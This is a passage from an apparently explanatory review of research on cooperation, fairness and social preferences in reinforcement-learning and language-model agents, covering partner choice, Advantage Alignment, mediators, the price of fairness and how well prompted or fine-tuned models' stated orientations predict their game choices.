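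Partner choice also makes punishment more effective. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared reinforcement learners that could punish those who had defected on them, with and without a choice of partner. When agents could not choose partners, cooperation rose for a while and then free-riding returned. Agents that could choose came to prefer partners that cooperated or punished justly, and cooperation ended up higher. Adding third-party punishment slowed learning, probably because the agents had more to work out.

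In these experiments, agents did not need to care about each other to cooperate, because partner choice can make cooperation benefit selfish learners. Altruists should also benefit, since partner choice changes whom they meet. But an unconditional altruist that keeps choosing to help defectors would gain little from being able to leave them.

### Greedy learners and cooperative language models

When partners stay together and learn from each other, an agent's actions can reveal its concern for others. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) used simulations and mathematical analysis to show that two learners that each pursue only their own payoff can both end up worse off. Selfish learning was unstable in most classical two-player repeated games, and selection on long-run payoffs favoured learning rules that included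 some social preference. This result is more hopeful for agents that care about others than the result for a single game, because a selfish partner can learn that cooperation brings a better response.

Language models are a harder test, because one model can be trained specifically to exploit another. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models in three two-player games. Each agent learned to raise its own reward and treated its partner as part of the environment. The first game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about it.

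In the second game, the agents repeatedly divide hats, books and balls that are worth different amounts to each. If their combined requests exceed the supply, they receive shares in proportion to what they asked for. This creates a dilemma. Suppose the supply is ten hats, worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other, and ten books with the opposite values. If both agents ask only for the items they value most, each gets 100. If both ask for everything, each gets 55. If one asks for everything and the other asks only for the items it values most, the first gets 105 and the second gets 50.

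The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each agent privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand that determines how much it values some coins. The agents exchange one message each and then propose a split. They see both hands before the next round, so each can find out whether its partner was honest.

In all three games, the trained models' average rewards fell to the level of mutual greed, although language models usually start with a tendency to cooperate. Piche and colleagues then set such greedy agents against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model released by OpenAI in 2025. At low reasoning effort, it was too cooperative, and the greedy agents exploited it. They had learned to exploit others by optimising their own rewards, without being trained to be hostile.

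It is still unclear how common this weakness is among models. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which older language models were more forgiving than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and slower to retaliate, which would make them easy to exploit. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested consistently defected in games played only once, which protects them from exploitation but also loses the benefits of cooperation.

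The remedy that Piche and colleagues tested, Advantage Alignment, trains agents to respond to how a partner treats them. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

β × (agent's own recent advantages, added up) × (partner's current advantage)

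The constant β sets the strength of this term, and older advantages count for less. The term reinforces actions that help the agent's partner if the agent has been doing better than expected, and discourages them if it has been doing worse. For example, if the agent's recent advantages add up to −2 and an action would give its partner an advantage of 1, the term is −2β, which pushes the agent away from that action. The agent still aims to maximise its own reward, but it learns to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner.

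Agents trained this way earned more together than ordinary selfish learners in all three games, and greedy agents did not exploit them. Piche and colleagues also held one of these agents fixed while an ordinary selfish learner trained against it. The learner did not find a way to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. This is a stronger test than pairing the agent with an already trained greedy agent, because the learner can search for weaknesses.

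Two features of the training helped make this possible. The agents practised against earlier versions of themselves as well as the current one, so they did not learn to handle only one kind of partner. They also had information about their partners' rewards during training. The finished agent does not need that information, but agents from competing companies might be unable to train together in this way. The games also involved only two players, so an agent could not hide its defection among the actions of others.

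### Handing the decision to a mediator

To cooperate conditionally, an agent needs some evidence of how its partner behaves, and it has none in a single encounter with a stranger. A reputation can supply that evidence, while a binding commitment can make it unnecessary. One such commitment is delegating to a mediator, which Tewolde and colleagues tested. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gets the following.

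| Own choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

An agent that delegates to the mediator never gets 0. It does at least as well as it would by defecting, and better if its partner also delegates. So it can cooperate safely without knowing whether its partner is altruistic, as long as it trusts the mediator to follow the plan.

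An altruist may still refuse this protection. If it expects its partner to defect, delegating gives each of them 1, while cooperating gives it 0 and its partner 5. With a weight above 1/4 on its partner's payoff, it prefers to cooperate, and the outcome in which the selfish agent exploits it remains an equilibrium. To prevent this, a designer has to make the altruist always delegate, or make its concern for its partner depend on whether the partner delegates. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested had selfish instructions and mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so their good results show that mediation works for selfish agents, but not how well it would protect models that care about their partners.

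## Equity against efficiency

A mediator that plays for two agents follows a plan, and someone has to choose that plan. The choice is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the largest total and splits it equally. It is harder when the largest total comes with an unequal split. Suppose two agents can do a joint task in three ways, with these results:

| Payoffs | Sum | Product | Smallest payoff |
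|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| 7 and 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Suppose two agents must jointly choose one of three pairs of payoffs: 10 and 2, 7 and 4, or 5 and 5. If they maximise the sum, they choose 10 and 2. If they maximise the product, which economists call Nash welfare, they choose 7 and 4. If they follow the maximin rule, which makes the smallest payoff as large as possible, they choose 5 and 5.

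The rankings by sum and by smallest payoff can change with the units each agent uses. If the second agent used units half the size, its payoffs would be 4, 8 and 10. Maximin would then pick the second option instead of the third, and the sum would no longer favour the first. The product would double for every option, so its ranking would stay the same. This is useful when agents from different owners measure payoffs in different units. But the product works only when payoffs are positive, because two agents that fined each other down to −10 each would have a product of 100.

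If the better-off agent chooses, what it picks depends on its guilt, β. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the three options give it utilities of 10 − 8β, 7 − 3β and 5. It picks the first when β is below 0.6, the second, the compromise, only in the narrow range between 0.6 and 0.67, and the third, the equal split, when β is higher. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, nobody has a β above 0.6, and so no one in that position would choose the equal split.

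### One formula for all three rules

The three rules are special cases of a formula that economists call the constant-elasticity function. For two payoffs x and y that count equally, it is

(½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is the average of the two payoffs, which ranks outcomes in the same order as their sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the square root of their product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the smaller payoff. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily a gain to one agent makes up for a loss to the other.

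In the example, the formula picks 10 and 2 when ρ is above about 0.62, and 5 and 5 when it is below about −1.49. Between those values, it picks 7 and 4. A designer can therefore set the degree of concern for the worse-off agent instead of choosing one of three fixed rules, but still has to justify the value of ρ. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) treats the choice of such an objective as a design problem in its own right.

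### The price of fairness

In 2011 the same three researchers studied how much of the total a group can lose by being fair. Their "price of fairness" is the gap between the largest possible total and the total under a fair rule, divided by the largest possible total. In the example, it is 1/12 (8 per cent) for the product and 2/12 (17 per cent) for maximin.

"The Price of Fairness" proves upper bounds on the fraction of the maximum total payoff that a group of *n* agents loses by choosing a fair outcome. The bounds hold if every agent would get the same maximum payoff when the group served it alone, and if the group can mix any two outcomes, for instance by dividing its time between them. The loss is then at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* when the group maximizes the product of payoffs, and 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² when it maximizes the lowest payoff (maximin).

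| Agents | Highest price, product | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 31% | 44% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The 17 per cent in the example exceeds the bound of 11 per cent because the two agents' highest payoffs differ. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) improves the bound for the product when the number of agents is not a perfect square. For two agents, the highest possible price is 6.7 per cent instead of 8.6.

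Fairness greatly reduces the total payoff only when some agent needs far more resources than the others to get the same payoff. Suppose nine agents each need one of nine machines, and a tenth has a job that needs all nine at once. Each agent's payoff is the share of the day for which it can work. The total is highest, at 9, when the tenth agent is shut out. Maximin gives every agent half the day, which lowers the total to 5, a loss of 44 per cent. Maximising the product of payoffs gives the tenth agent a tenth of the day and the others the rest. Every agent still gets some time, and the total is 8.2, a loss of only 9 per cent.

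### When equity raises the total

These calculations assume that the agents accept whatever the rule assigns them. Suppose instead that the better-off agent proposes one of the three options in the first example, and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Accepting 2 while the proposer gets 10 has a utility of 2 − 8α, so an agent with envy α above 1/4 refuses. Accepting 4 while the proposer gets 7 has a utility of 4 − 3α, so only an agent with envy above 4/3 refuses. The results below assume that responders have the envy that Fehr and Schmidt estimated in people.

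| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected payoff | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 30% | 3 | 3.6 |
| 7 and 4 | 90% | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 5 and 5 | 100% | 5 | 10 |

A designer who cared only about the total would now narrowly prefer the equal split, while a selfish proposer would offer 7 and 4. Equity supports efficiency here because the worse-off agent can walk away. It would also do so if that agent could retaliate or stop working.

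Side payments can remove the conflict. If the agents choose the outcome that gives them 10 and 2, and the first then pays the second 4, each ends with 6, which is better for both than 5 and 5. Part of the payment can even be lost on the way. If the first agent pays 5, it keeps 5, and the second also ends with at least 5 as long as at least 60 per cent of the payment arrives. When payoffs are money or computing time, a group can therefore maximise the total first and share it afterwards. The group needs someone to enforce the payment, and it has to allow for agents working less hard because they expect to give up part of what they earn.

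The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce presented in 2020, dealt with that last problem. In their simulated economy, workers with different skills learned to gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner learned to set income taxes. As the workers adapted to the taxes, the planner adjusted the taxes in response. The planner's main objective was total income multiplied by an equality index that runs from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner's taxes did 16 per cent better on this trade-off than established tax rules, including one from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

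Total income affects the objective less than it seems to. With two agents, total income times the index always equals twice the smaller income, so the three options score 4, 8 and 10 and rank exactly as they do under maximin. The index has less weight in larger groups, but a good score on such a combined measure still depends on how its designers chose to combine the parts.

### What people choose

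Designers who want agents to treat this trade-off as people do need to know what people prefer. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin argued in 2002 that people mostly want to raise the total and help whoever has least, and care less about the differences between payoffs. In their model, a person's concern for the group is

δ × smallest payoff + (1 − δ) × total

and the person adds this to their own payoff with some weight. Someone who considered only the group would pick 10 and 2 when δ is below 1/3, 5 and 5 when it is above 1/2, and 7 and 4 in between.

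With two people, this is hard to tell apart from guilt, since both lead the person who is ahead to give something up for the one behind. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) therefore used groups of three in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*. Economics students in Berlin each chose one of three allocations of German marks, and 30 students made each choice. The middle number in the table is the chooser's own payoff.

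| Game | Option A | Option B | Option C | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Rich | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | 27% | 20% | 53% |
| Poor | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | 60% | 7% | 33% |

In the envy game, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts C, because C brings the other two players' payoffs closer to the chooser's overall, even though it lowers both. Only one student chose it. Even when choosing A meant accepting 7 marks instead of 9, 77 per cent chose A. In the rich game, the formula predicts A, but most students chose C, which doubles the smallest payoff and lowers the total from 25 to 21. In the poor game, the chooser cannot change the smallest payoff. The formula again predicts C, but most students chose the option with the largest total.

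When Engelmann and Strobel combined all their data in one statistical model, an extra mark for the poorest person raised the odds that students would choose an allocation by 49 per cent, and an extra mark in the total raised them by 23 per cent. Adding inequity aversion to the model explained nothing further, and it looked important only when they left out the smallest payoff. Some of what researchers take for a dislike of inequality may therefore be a wish to help the poorest.

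Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that the students were unusual. Economics students have chosen a subject that teaches them early to value efficiency. When Fehr and colleagues repeated the poor game with several groups, choices differed sharply between the groups.

| Group | Largest total (A) | Most equal (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Munich | 58% | 28% |
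| Other students, Munich | 25% | 54% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 54% | 31% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 33% | 52% |

In Fehr and colleagues' data, people with an economics background were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal allocation. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it, and political views made no difference. Fehr and colleagues also criticised the statistical model. Its measures of total payoff, own payoff and the two kinds of inequality are so closely linked that one of them has to be left out, and the result depends on which one.

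The reply shows convincingly that some groups care more than others about a large total. It is weaker as evidence for inequity aversion, because other motives also favour C in the poor game. A spiteful chooser would like C because it takes the most from the others. Someone who wanted to help the worst-off would also like C if they tried to raise the next smallest payoff when the smallest could not change, since C raises it from 5 to 7. Fehr and colleagues add that people may put equality first when they can affect each other's payoffs, as they can in the ultimatum game but could not in the classroom choices.

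For artificial agents, the two accounts differ most when an agent earns less than its partner. An envious agent will give up some of its own payoff to reduce a richer partner's, while one that values the total and the smallest payoff never gains from the reduction itself. The second agent also has less reason to punish, so designers who adopt this utility have to protect it from exploitation another way.

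### Altruism and fairness in one utility

Researchers at the University of Tokyo combined the two concerns in a learning agent. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, each agent uses the constant-elasticity function with unequal weights:

(α × own return^ρ + (1 − α) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the agent's selfishness, not its envy. Each agent's return is the sum of its future rewards, so apples that grow later count towards the value of cleaning now. The function handles losses separately because it cannot take negative returns.

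The preprint appeared in July 2026 but is formatted for a 2022 conference, and it compares the design only with older methods. It also says that an agent with ρ = 0 ignores inequality. The neutral value is in fact ρ = 1. Near 0 the function behaves like a product, and an agent cares a great deal about an unequal result. The Cleanup agents had α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If such an agent could divide 100 points, it would value the options like this:

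| Own share and other's share | Value at ρ = 1 | Value at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 and 100 | 70 | 17 |

At ρ = 1 the agent would give everything away. At ρ = 0.2 it would prefer an equal split to either side getting everything, but its favourite division would be to keep about a quarter, because it still gives the other agent more than twice the weight it gives itself.

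The researchers trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed, with ten runs per design. In the table, equality and evenness of work both range from 0 to 1. Equality is 0 when one agent gets all the reward, and evenness of work is 0 when one agent does all the cleaning.

| Agents | Reward per step | Equality | Evenness of work | Runs where both cleaned |
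|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 |
| Team reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 |

Here, the more equitable arrangement was also the more efficient one. The team-reward pairs spent almost as much time cleaning, 28 per cent against 30, but one agent in each pair did all of it, and the pairs earned about 40 per cent less. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten runs with the new design.

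Lowering α, which makes agents more altruistic, increased the amount of cleaning, but at very low values of α one agent again did most of the work and the rewards became unequal. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed the amount of cleaning but spread both the work and the rewards more evenly.

In Harvest, with ρ = 0.6, the new design earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the team reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. Even selfish pairs scored 0.99 for equality while they stripped the field, so there was little inequality to correct. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so the differences are less certain than in Cleanup. In both games, the researchers tuned α and ρ for their own design, and the inequity-averse agents judged only past rewards, which may partly explain their poor results.

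Larger groups in Cleanup have given mixed results. McKee and colleagues' best mixed populations beat the all-altruist ones on both the total and equality, but Mohamed and colleagues' fairest group produced somewhat less than one that left nearly all the cleaning to two agents. Specialists save the time that others spend walking between the river and the field. Sharing the work equally therefore probably raises the total when one cleaner cannot keep up, and lowers it when one or two can. In the second case, sharing the apples instead of the work would make the group more equal with a smaller loss to the total.

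### When cooperation lowers welfare

So far, the total has included only what the agents receive. If someone spends resources to make them cooperate, a designer who cares about efficiency has to subtract that spending from the total, and the outcome with the most cooperation may no longer be the best.

*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares cooperation and welfare in model populations of 50 agents that play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and tend to copy whoever earns more. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gives 0. In one version, some cooperators give up 1 to punish each defector they meet. In another, they give up 1 to reward each cooperator. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward usually produced higher welfare. More damaging punishments tended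 to raise cooperation but lower welfare.

In a third version, an outside institution pays for the incentives. A reward for cooperating and an equally large fine for defecting have the same effect on behaviour, because both widen the payoff gap between the two choices by the same amount. They differ in their effect on total welfare, since spending 1 to raise a payoff by 1 only moves resources from the institution to the group, while spending 1 to lower a payoff by 1 leaves the two together 2 worse off.

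Incentives that are too strong can therefore lower welfare. When each point the institution spent raised a cooperator's payoff by only 0.7, welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, although only about half of the agents then cooperated. The institution spends 1.71 to give a reward of that size, so 0.51 is lost each time. At rewards above 2.33, the loss exceeds the entire gain from cooperation, even if everyone cooperates. For fines, welfare was positive only when each point spent took more than 2 from a defector. When each point took 3, welfare was highest with a fine of about 1.6, and about 80 per cent of agents cooperated.

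*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves related results mathematically and finds that the incentive that maximises welfare is either zero or close to a value given by a simple formula. It also shows that when rewards are efficient and agents closely copy successful peers, welfare can rise, fall and rise again as the reward grows. A designer who increases a reward step by step and stops at the first drop may therefore miss a better level. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that stable populations with similar levels of cooperation can have very different net welfare. These models leave out foresight and reputation, so their exact optima would not apply to more capable agents, but designers would still have to account for the expense of incentives.

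Some language models cooperate without any incentive, even though it leaves the group worse off. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute to a pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone lost their savings with a probability that the researchers varied. When that probability is below one half, the group does best on average if nobody contributes. At 30 per cent, each player keeps an average of 28 units if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if everyone contributes an equal share of the target.

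Four of the five models tested contributed even when the risk was zero. In that case, equal contributions that reach the target cut the group's savings from 240 to 120 and protect nobody. Concern for others cannot explain this, because the others lose too. The original instructions said that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording did not change the pattern. Most of the models contributed less when told that only their own payoff mattered. Researchers who measure cooperation by the amount contributed would rate such agents highly even though their contributions leave the group with less.

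## Whether a language model's stated orientation predicts its choices

Huynh and colleagues' language models contributed to a pool even when contributing helped nobody, so the amount a model gives away is weak evidence of the weight it places on others. The designer of a reinforcement learner at least knows what that weight is meant to be, but a language-model agent has no utility function that a designer can inspect and edit. The designer can tell the model to be prosocial, or train it on examples of prosocial choices, and then has to infer the weight from its behaviour.

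### From choices to weights

To make this inference, researchers offer the model many choices, assume a form for its utility, and search for the weights that make its choices most likely. They also have to allow for noise, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The usual rule gives the probability of choosing the first of two options as

1/(1 + e^(−D/λ))

where D is the first option's utility minus the second's and λ is the amount of noise. With little noise the agent nearly always picks the option with the higher utility, and with a lot of noise it picks almost at random.

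A single choice cannot separate noise from concern for others. Suppose a model's utility is its own payoff plus *a* times the other player's, and it chooses 85 each over 100 for itself and 50 for the other player 73 per cent of the time. A weight of *a* = 1/2 with a noise level of λ = 2.5 would produce this result, but so would *a* = 1 with λ = 20. A second choice, in which the model can give up 15 so that the other player gains only 15, would distinguish the two cases. The model would do so 5 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Researchers therefore need to vary the payoffs widely.

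### What GPT-4o's guilt measures

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They repeated an experiment that van Leeuwen and Alger had run with 112 people. The experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, an ultimatum game and a trust game. In the trust game, one player can hand over money, which then grows, and the other can return part of it or keep it all. Each game had six versions with different payoffs. GPT-4o played each version 50 times, stating what it would do in both roles and what it expected the other player to do.

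| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate as first mover | 30% | 97% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate with a cooperator | 31% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate with a defector | 6% | 2% |
| Trust game: hand over money | 44% | 97% |
| Trust game: return part of it | 33% | 95% |
| Ultimatum game: propose an equal split | 51% | 96% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

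Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function with envy, guilt and the *homo moralis* weight *k*. They estimated GPT-4o's guilt at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy at 0.04, compared with 0.16. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a policy note by three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, gives the model's guilt as 0.67 and its envy as 0.18, without explaining the change. GPT-4o's guilt is more than twice the human level in both sets of estimates, but its envy is much lower than people's in the first and about the same in the second.

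A high guilt estimate does not show that the model weighs inequality against its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second mover needs a guilt of at least (T − R)/(T − S) to cooperate with a cooperator. This threshold ranges from 0.08 to 0.56 across the six sets of payoffs, so an agent with a guilt of 0.61 returns cooperation in all of them. An agent that always cooperates with cooperators, whatever the payoffs, would do the same. People returned cooperation between 15 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o did so between 90 and 100 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o follows a fixed rule of this kind, and they treat their estimates as a summary of its behaviour.

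The two explanations predict different choices when the temptation is larger. With T = 90, R = 30 and S = 10, the threshold is 0.75, so an agent with a guilt of 0.61 would defect, while one that followed the rule would still cooperate. None of the six versions tested this.

A smaller study, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), also found more guilt than envy. It had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game for pools of 2 to 10 units, and estimated the model's guilt at 0.54 and its envy at 0.45. Both estimates are doubtful. The model accepted almost any positive offer, and by Fehr and Schmidt's formula an agent that accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an envy of at most 0.125. The guilt estimate comes from the model's offers, but a selfish proposer would also offer a lot if it expected low offers to be rejected.

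Corazzini and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the human pattern, because they use older estimates in which people have more envy than guilt. Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants had more guilt than envy, so GPT-4o seems to exaggerate a human tendency instead of reversing it. Not all language models show high guilt. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason before answering. Both almost never cooperated, except that they accepted offers in the ultimatum game.

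### Training on an explicit utility

Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o either to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions still cooperated a lot, and neither adjusted to the payoffs as its instructions implied.

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on new examples. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi had already explored fine-tuning towards cooperative moral behaviour in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). Lu and colleagues instead calculated the best strategy under a chosen utility and used these solutions, with the reasoning written out, as training examples. One copy of GPT-4o got 400 examples for a selfish agent, and another got 400 for a *homo moralis* with *k* = 0.5. All the examples came from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves before the other.

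| Agent | Guilt | Envy | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Selfish agent: intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agent: estimated | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| *Homo moralis*: intended | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| *Homo moralis*: estimated | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.41 |

Training moved the *homo moralis* agent most of the way to the intended *k*, but the agent kept most of GPT-4o's guilt. It responded to payoffs, since it always cooperated with a cooperator in five versions of the game but did so only 32 per cent of the time in the sixth, where the temptation to defect was greatest.

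The selfish agent's choices fit its utility less well. As a second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma it always defected, as intended, but as a first mover it always cooperated. In the version with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, its stated expectations implied that it would earn about 28 points by cooperating and about 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues think the training set caused the cooperation, because it contained many cases where cooperating first was the best choice.

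In the other two games, the selfish agent acted even less selfishly. It returned money 55 per cent of the time in the trust game, where a selfish agent would keep everything. When returning money would leave each player with 60, it did so 24 per cent of the time if it could have kept 80, and 66 per cent of the time if it could have kept 90. In the ultimatum game, it always refused 15 points, even though refusing left it with 10. The agent had learned how to play one position in one game but had only partly learned the utility behind it.

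Lu and colleagues also had the models repeatedly set prices as one of two competing sellers. When the prompt encouraged high profits, the original GPT-4o charged the most and the *homo moralis* agent charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the *homo moralis* agent charged well below the level at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price. Lu and colleagues think this suggests that moral preferences make pricing more competitive.

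The utility implies the opposite. A seller that gives weight to what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should charge more than a selfish seller, because the two earn most together at the monopoly price. Training clearly affected the model's pricing, but not because the model applied the utility to the sellers' profits. It may have learned a broader idea of moral conduct that includes fairness to customers. Designers who train a model on a utility should therefore check its behavior in each new setting, even when the change looks welcome.

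### An orientation in the prompt

A more detailed prompt can have a larger effect than a one-sentence persona. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave models real people's complete answers to the slider measure, along with the resulting angle and its label, and told the models to act accordingly. The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game.

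The first player can take 30 points and leave 10 for the second player, or pass. Each pass adds 40 points to the total and gives the other player the same choice, and whoever ends the game takes three quarters of the total. If nobody has ended the game after six turns, both players get nothing in one version and half the total each in the other. In both versions, if both players are selfish and reason backwards from the end, the first player would end the game on the first turn.

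An agent that cares about the other player's payoff can have reason to pass even if that player will take at the next turn. Passing at the first turn lowers the agent's own payoff from 30 to 20 and raises the other's from 10 to 60, so it is justified if the agent gives the other's payoff at least 10/50, or 0.2, of the weight it gives its own. Passing at the fifth turn lowers the agent's payoff from 150 to 60 and raises the other's from 50 to 180, which requires a weight of at least 0.69. A prosocial agent should therefore pass more often than a selfish one, and agents of every orientation should become more likely to stop as the game goes on.

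The eight models that Saponara and colleagues tested mostly behaved this way when given an orientation. They included four GPT-5 models and open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, all used without step-by-step reasoning. Models given higher angles were less likely to stop, except at the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing would have hurt both players.

To reproduce human play, the researchers gave each model 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was in a sample of people. They measured the average gap between each model's and people's probabilities of stopping at each turn.

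| Final outcome if nobody takes | Gap without profiles | Gap with profiles | Average reduction per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Equal split | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |

These reductions are smaller than they look. In the version that ends with nothing, only two of the models with profiles came closer to human play than an agent that tossed a coin at every turn. In the other version, all but three did. Without profiles, most models either stopped almost every time or passed almost every time at a given turn, while people varied. Mixing 56 profiles makes a model's average behaviour less extreme, which can bring it closer to human play even if the model assigns the wrong choices to the profiles.

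GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely in the version with an equal split. However, it and two other models had success rates below 23 per cent on a comprehension test of the rules. GPT-5.4 Mini may have associated the word "prosocial" with passing without working out what passing would do. That association would be enough to imitate people in a familiar game, but it would be a poor basis for an agent that has to apply an orientation to new rules.

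Saponara and colleagues also gave the slider measure to the models without assigning them an orientation. The average angle was higher when a model predicted a participant's choices than when it chose as a participant. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when choosing and prosocial when predicting. Reversing the order lowered the average angle but raised GPT-5.4's. The models' angles did not explain how they played the centipede game without a profile. People get very similar slider scores a week apart, but a single score from a language model may reflect the layout of the question more than the model's orientation.

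### Personas, instruments and dilemmas

The slider is one instrument and the centipede game is one kind of interaction, whereas *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 instruments with three social dilemmas. Ten of the instruments were established tests of social or environmental preferences, and the researchers designed the other five. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

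In each dilemma, a model received 10 tokens a round and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, it decided how many tokens to contribute. In the collective-risk game, players who contributed too little might lose part of what they had kept. In the third game, players drew on a shared stock that could collapse if they took too much. Choices also improved or damaged an environmental outcome that was worth no money to either player. Games lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt stated the partner's fixed rule.

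Abels and colleagues assumed the same utility for the instruments and the games:

money weight × [(1 − *m*) × own payoff + *m* × partner's payoff] − equality weight × payoff gap + environment weight × environmental outcome

The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1. A negative equality weight describes an agent that likes inequality. The share *m* means the same as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula.

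In the games, the researchers also estimated how each language model turned these preferences into choices. Their statistical model allows for noise, giving later rounds less weight or ignoring them, a habit of repeating the last move, and occasional random choices. Without these allowances, a short-sighted language model that contributed less than it needed to protect its own future payoff could look selfish. They estimated the preferences and these other tendencies together, using the combination that best explains all the observed choices.

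They first tested the models without telling them what to value. On the instruments, all three models gave their own and the partner's payoff about equal weight. In every game, *m*, the share of weight on the partner's payoff, was close to 0. Suppose each token an agent contributes to the public good returns 0.4 to the agent and gives the partner 0.8. The agent then loses 0.6 per token, so leaving aside equality and the environment, contributing is worthwhile if *m* is above 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. An agent with the preferences measured by the instruments would therefore contribute everything, while one with the preferences measured in the games would contribute nothing.

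Concern for the environment was also much weaker in the games than on the instruments, and the equality weight was near 0 in both. Poor planning cannot fully explain the gap. When Abels and colleagues used the instruments to predict only the last round, when there are no later rounds to plan for, all three models still earned more for themselves than predicted in every game.

Next, they gave the models 24 personas, 23 of which had definite target weights. Some personas cared about only one thing (their own money, their partner's money, equality, inequality or the environment), and others combined these. Overall, the estimated weights followed the targets closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 on the instruments.

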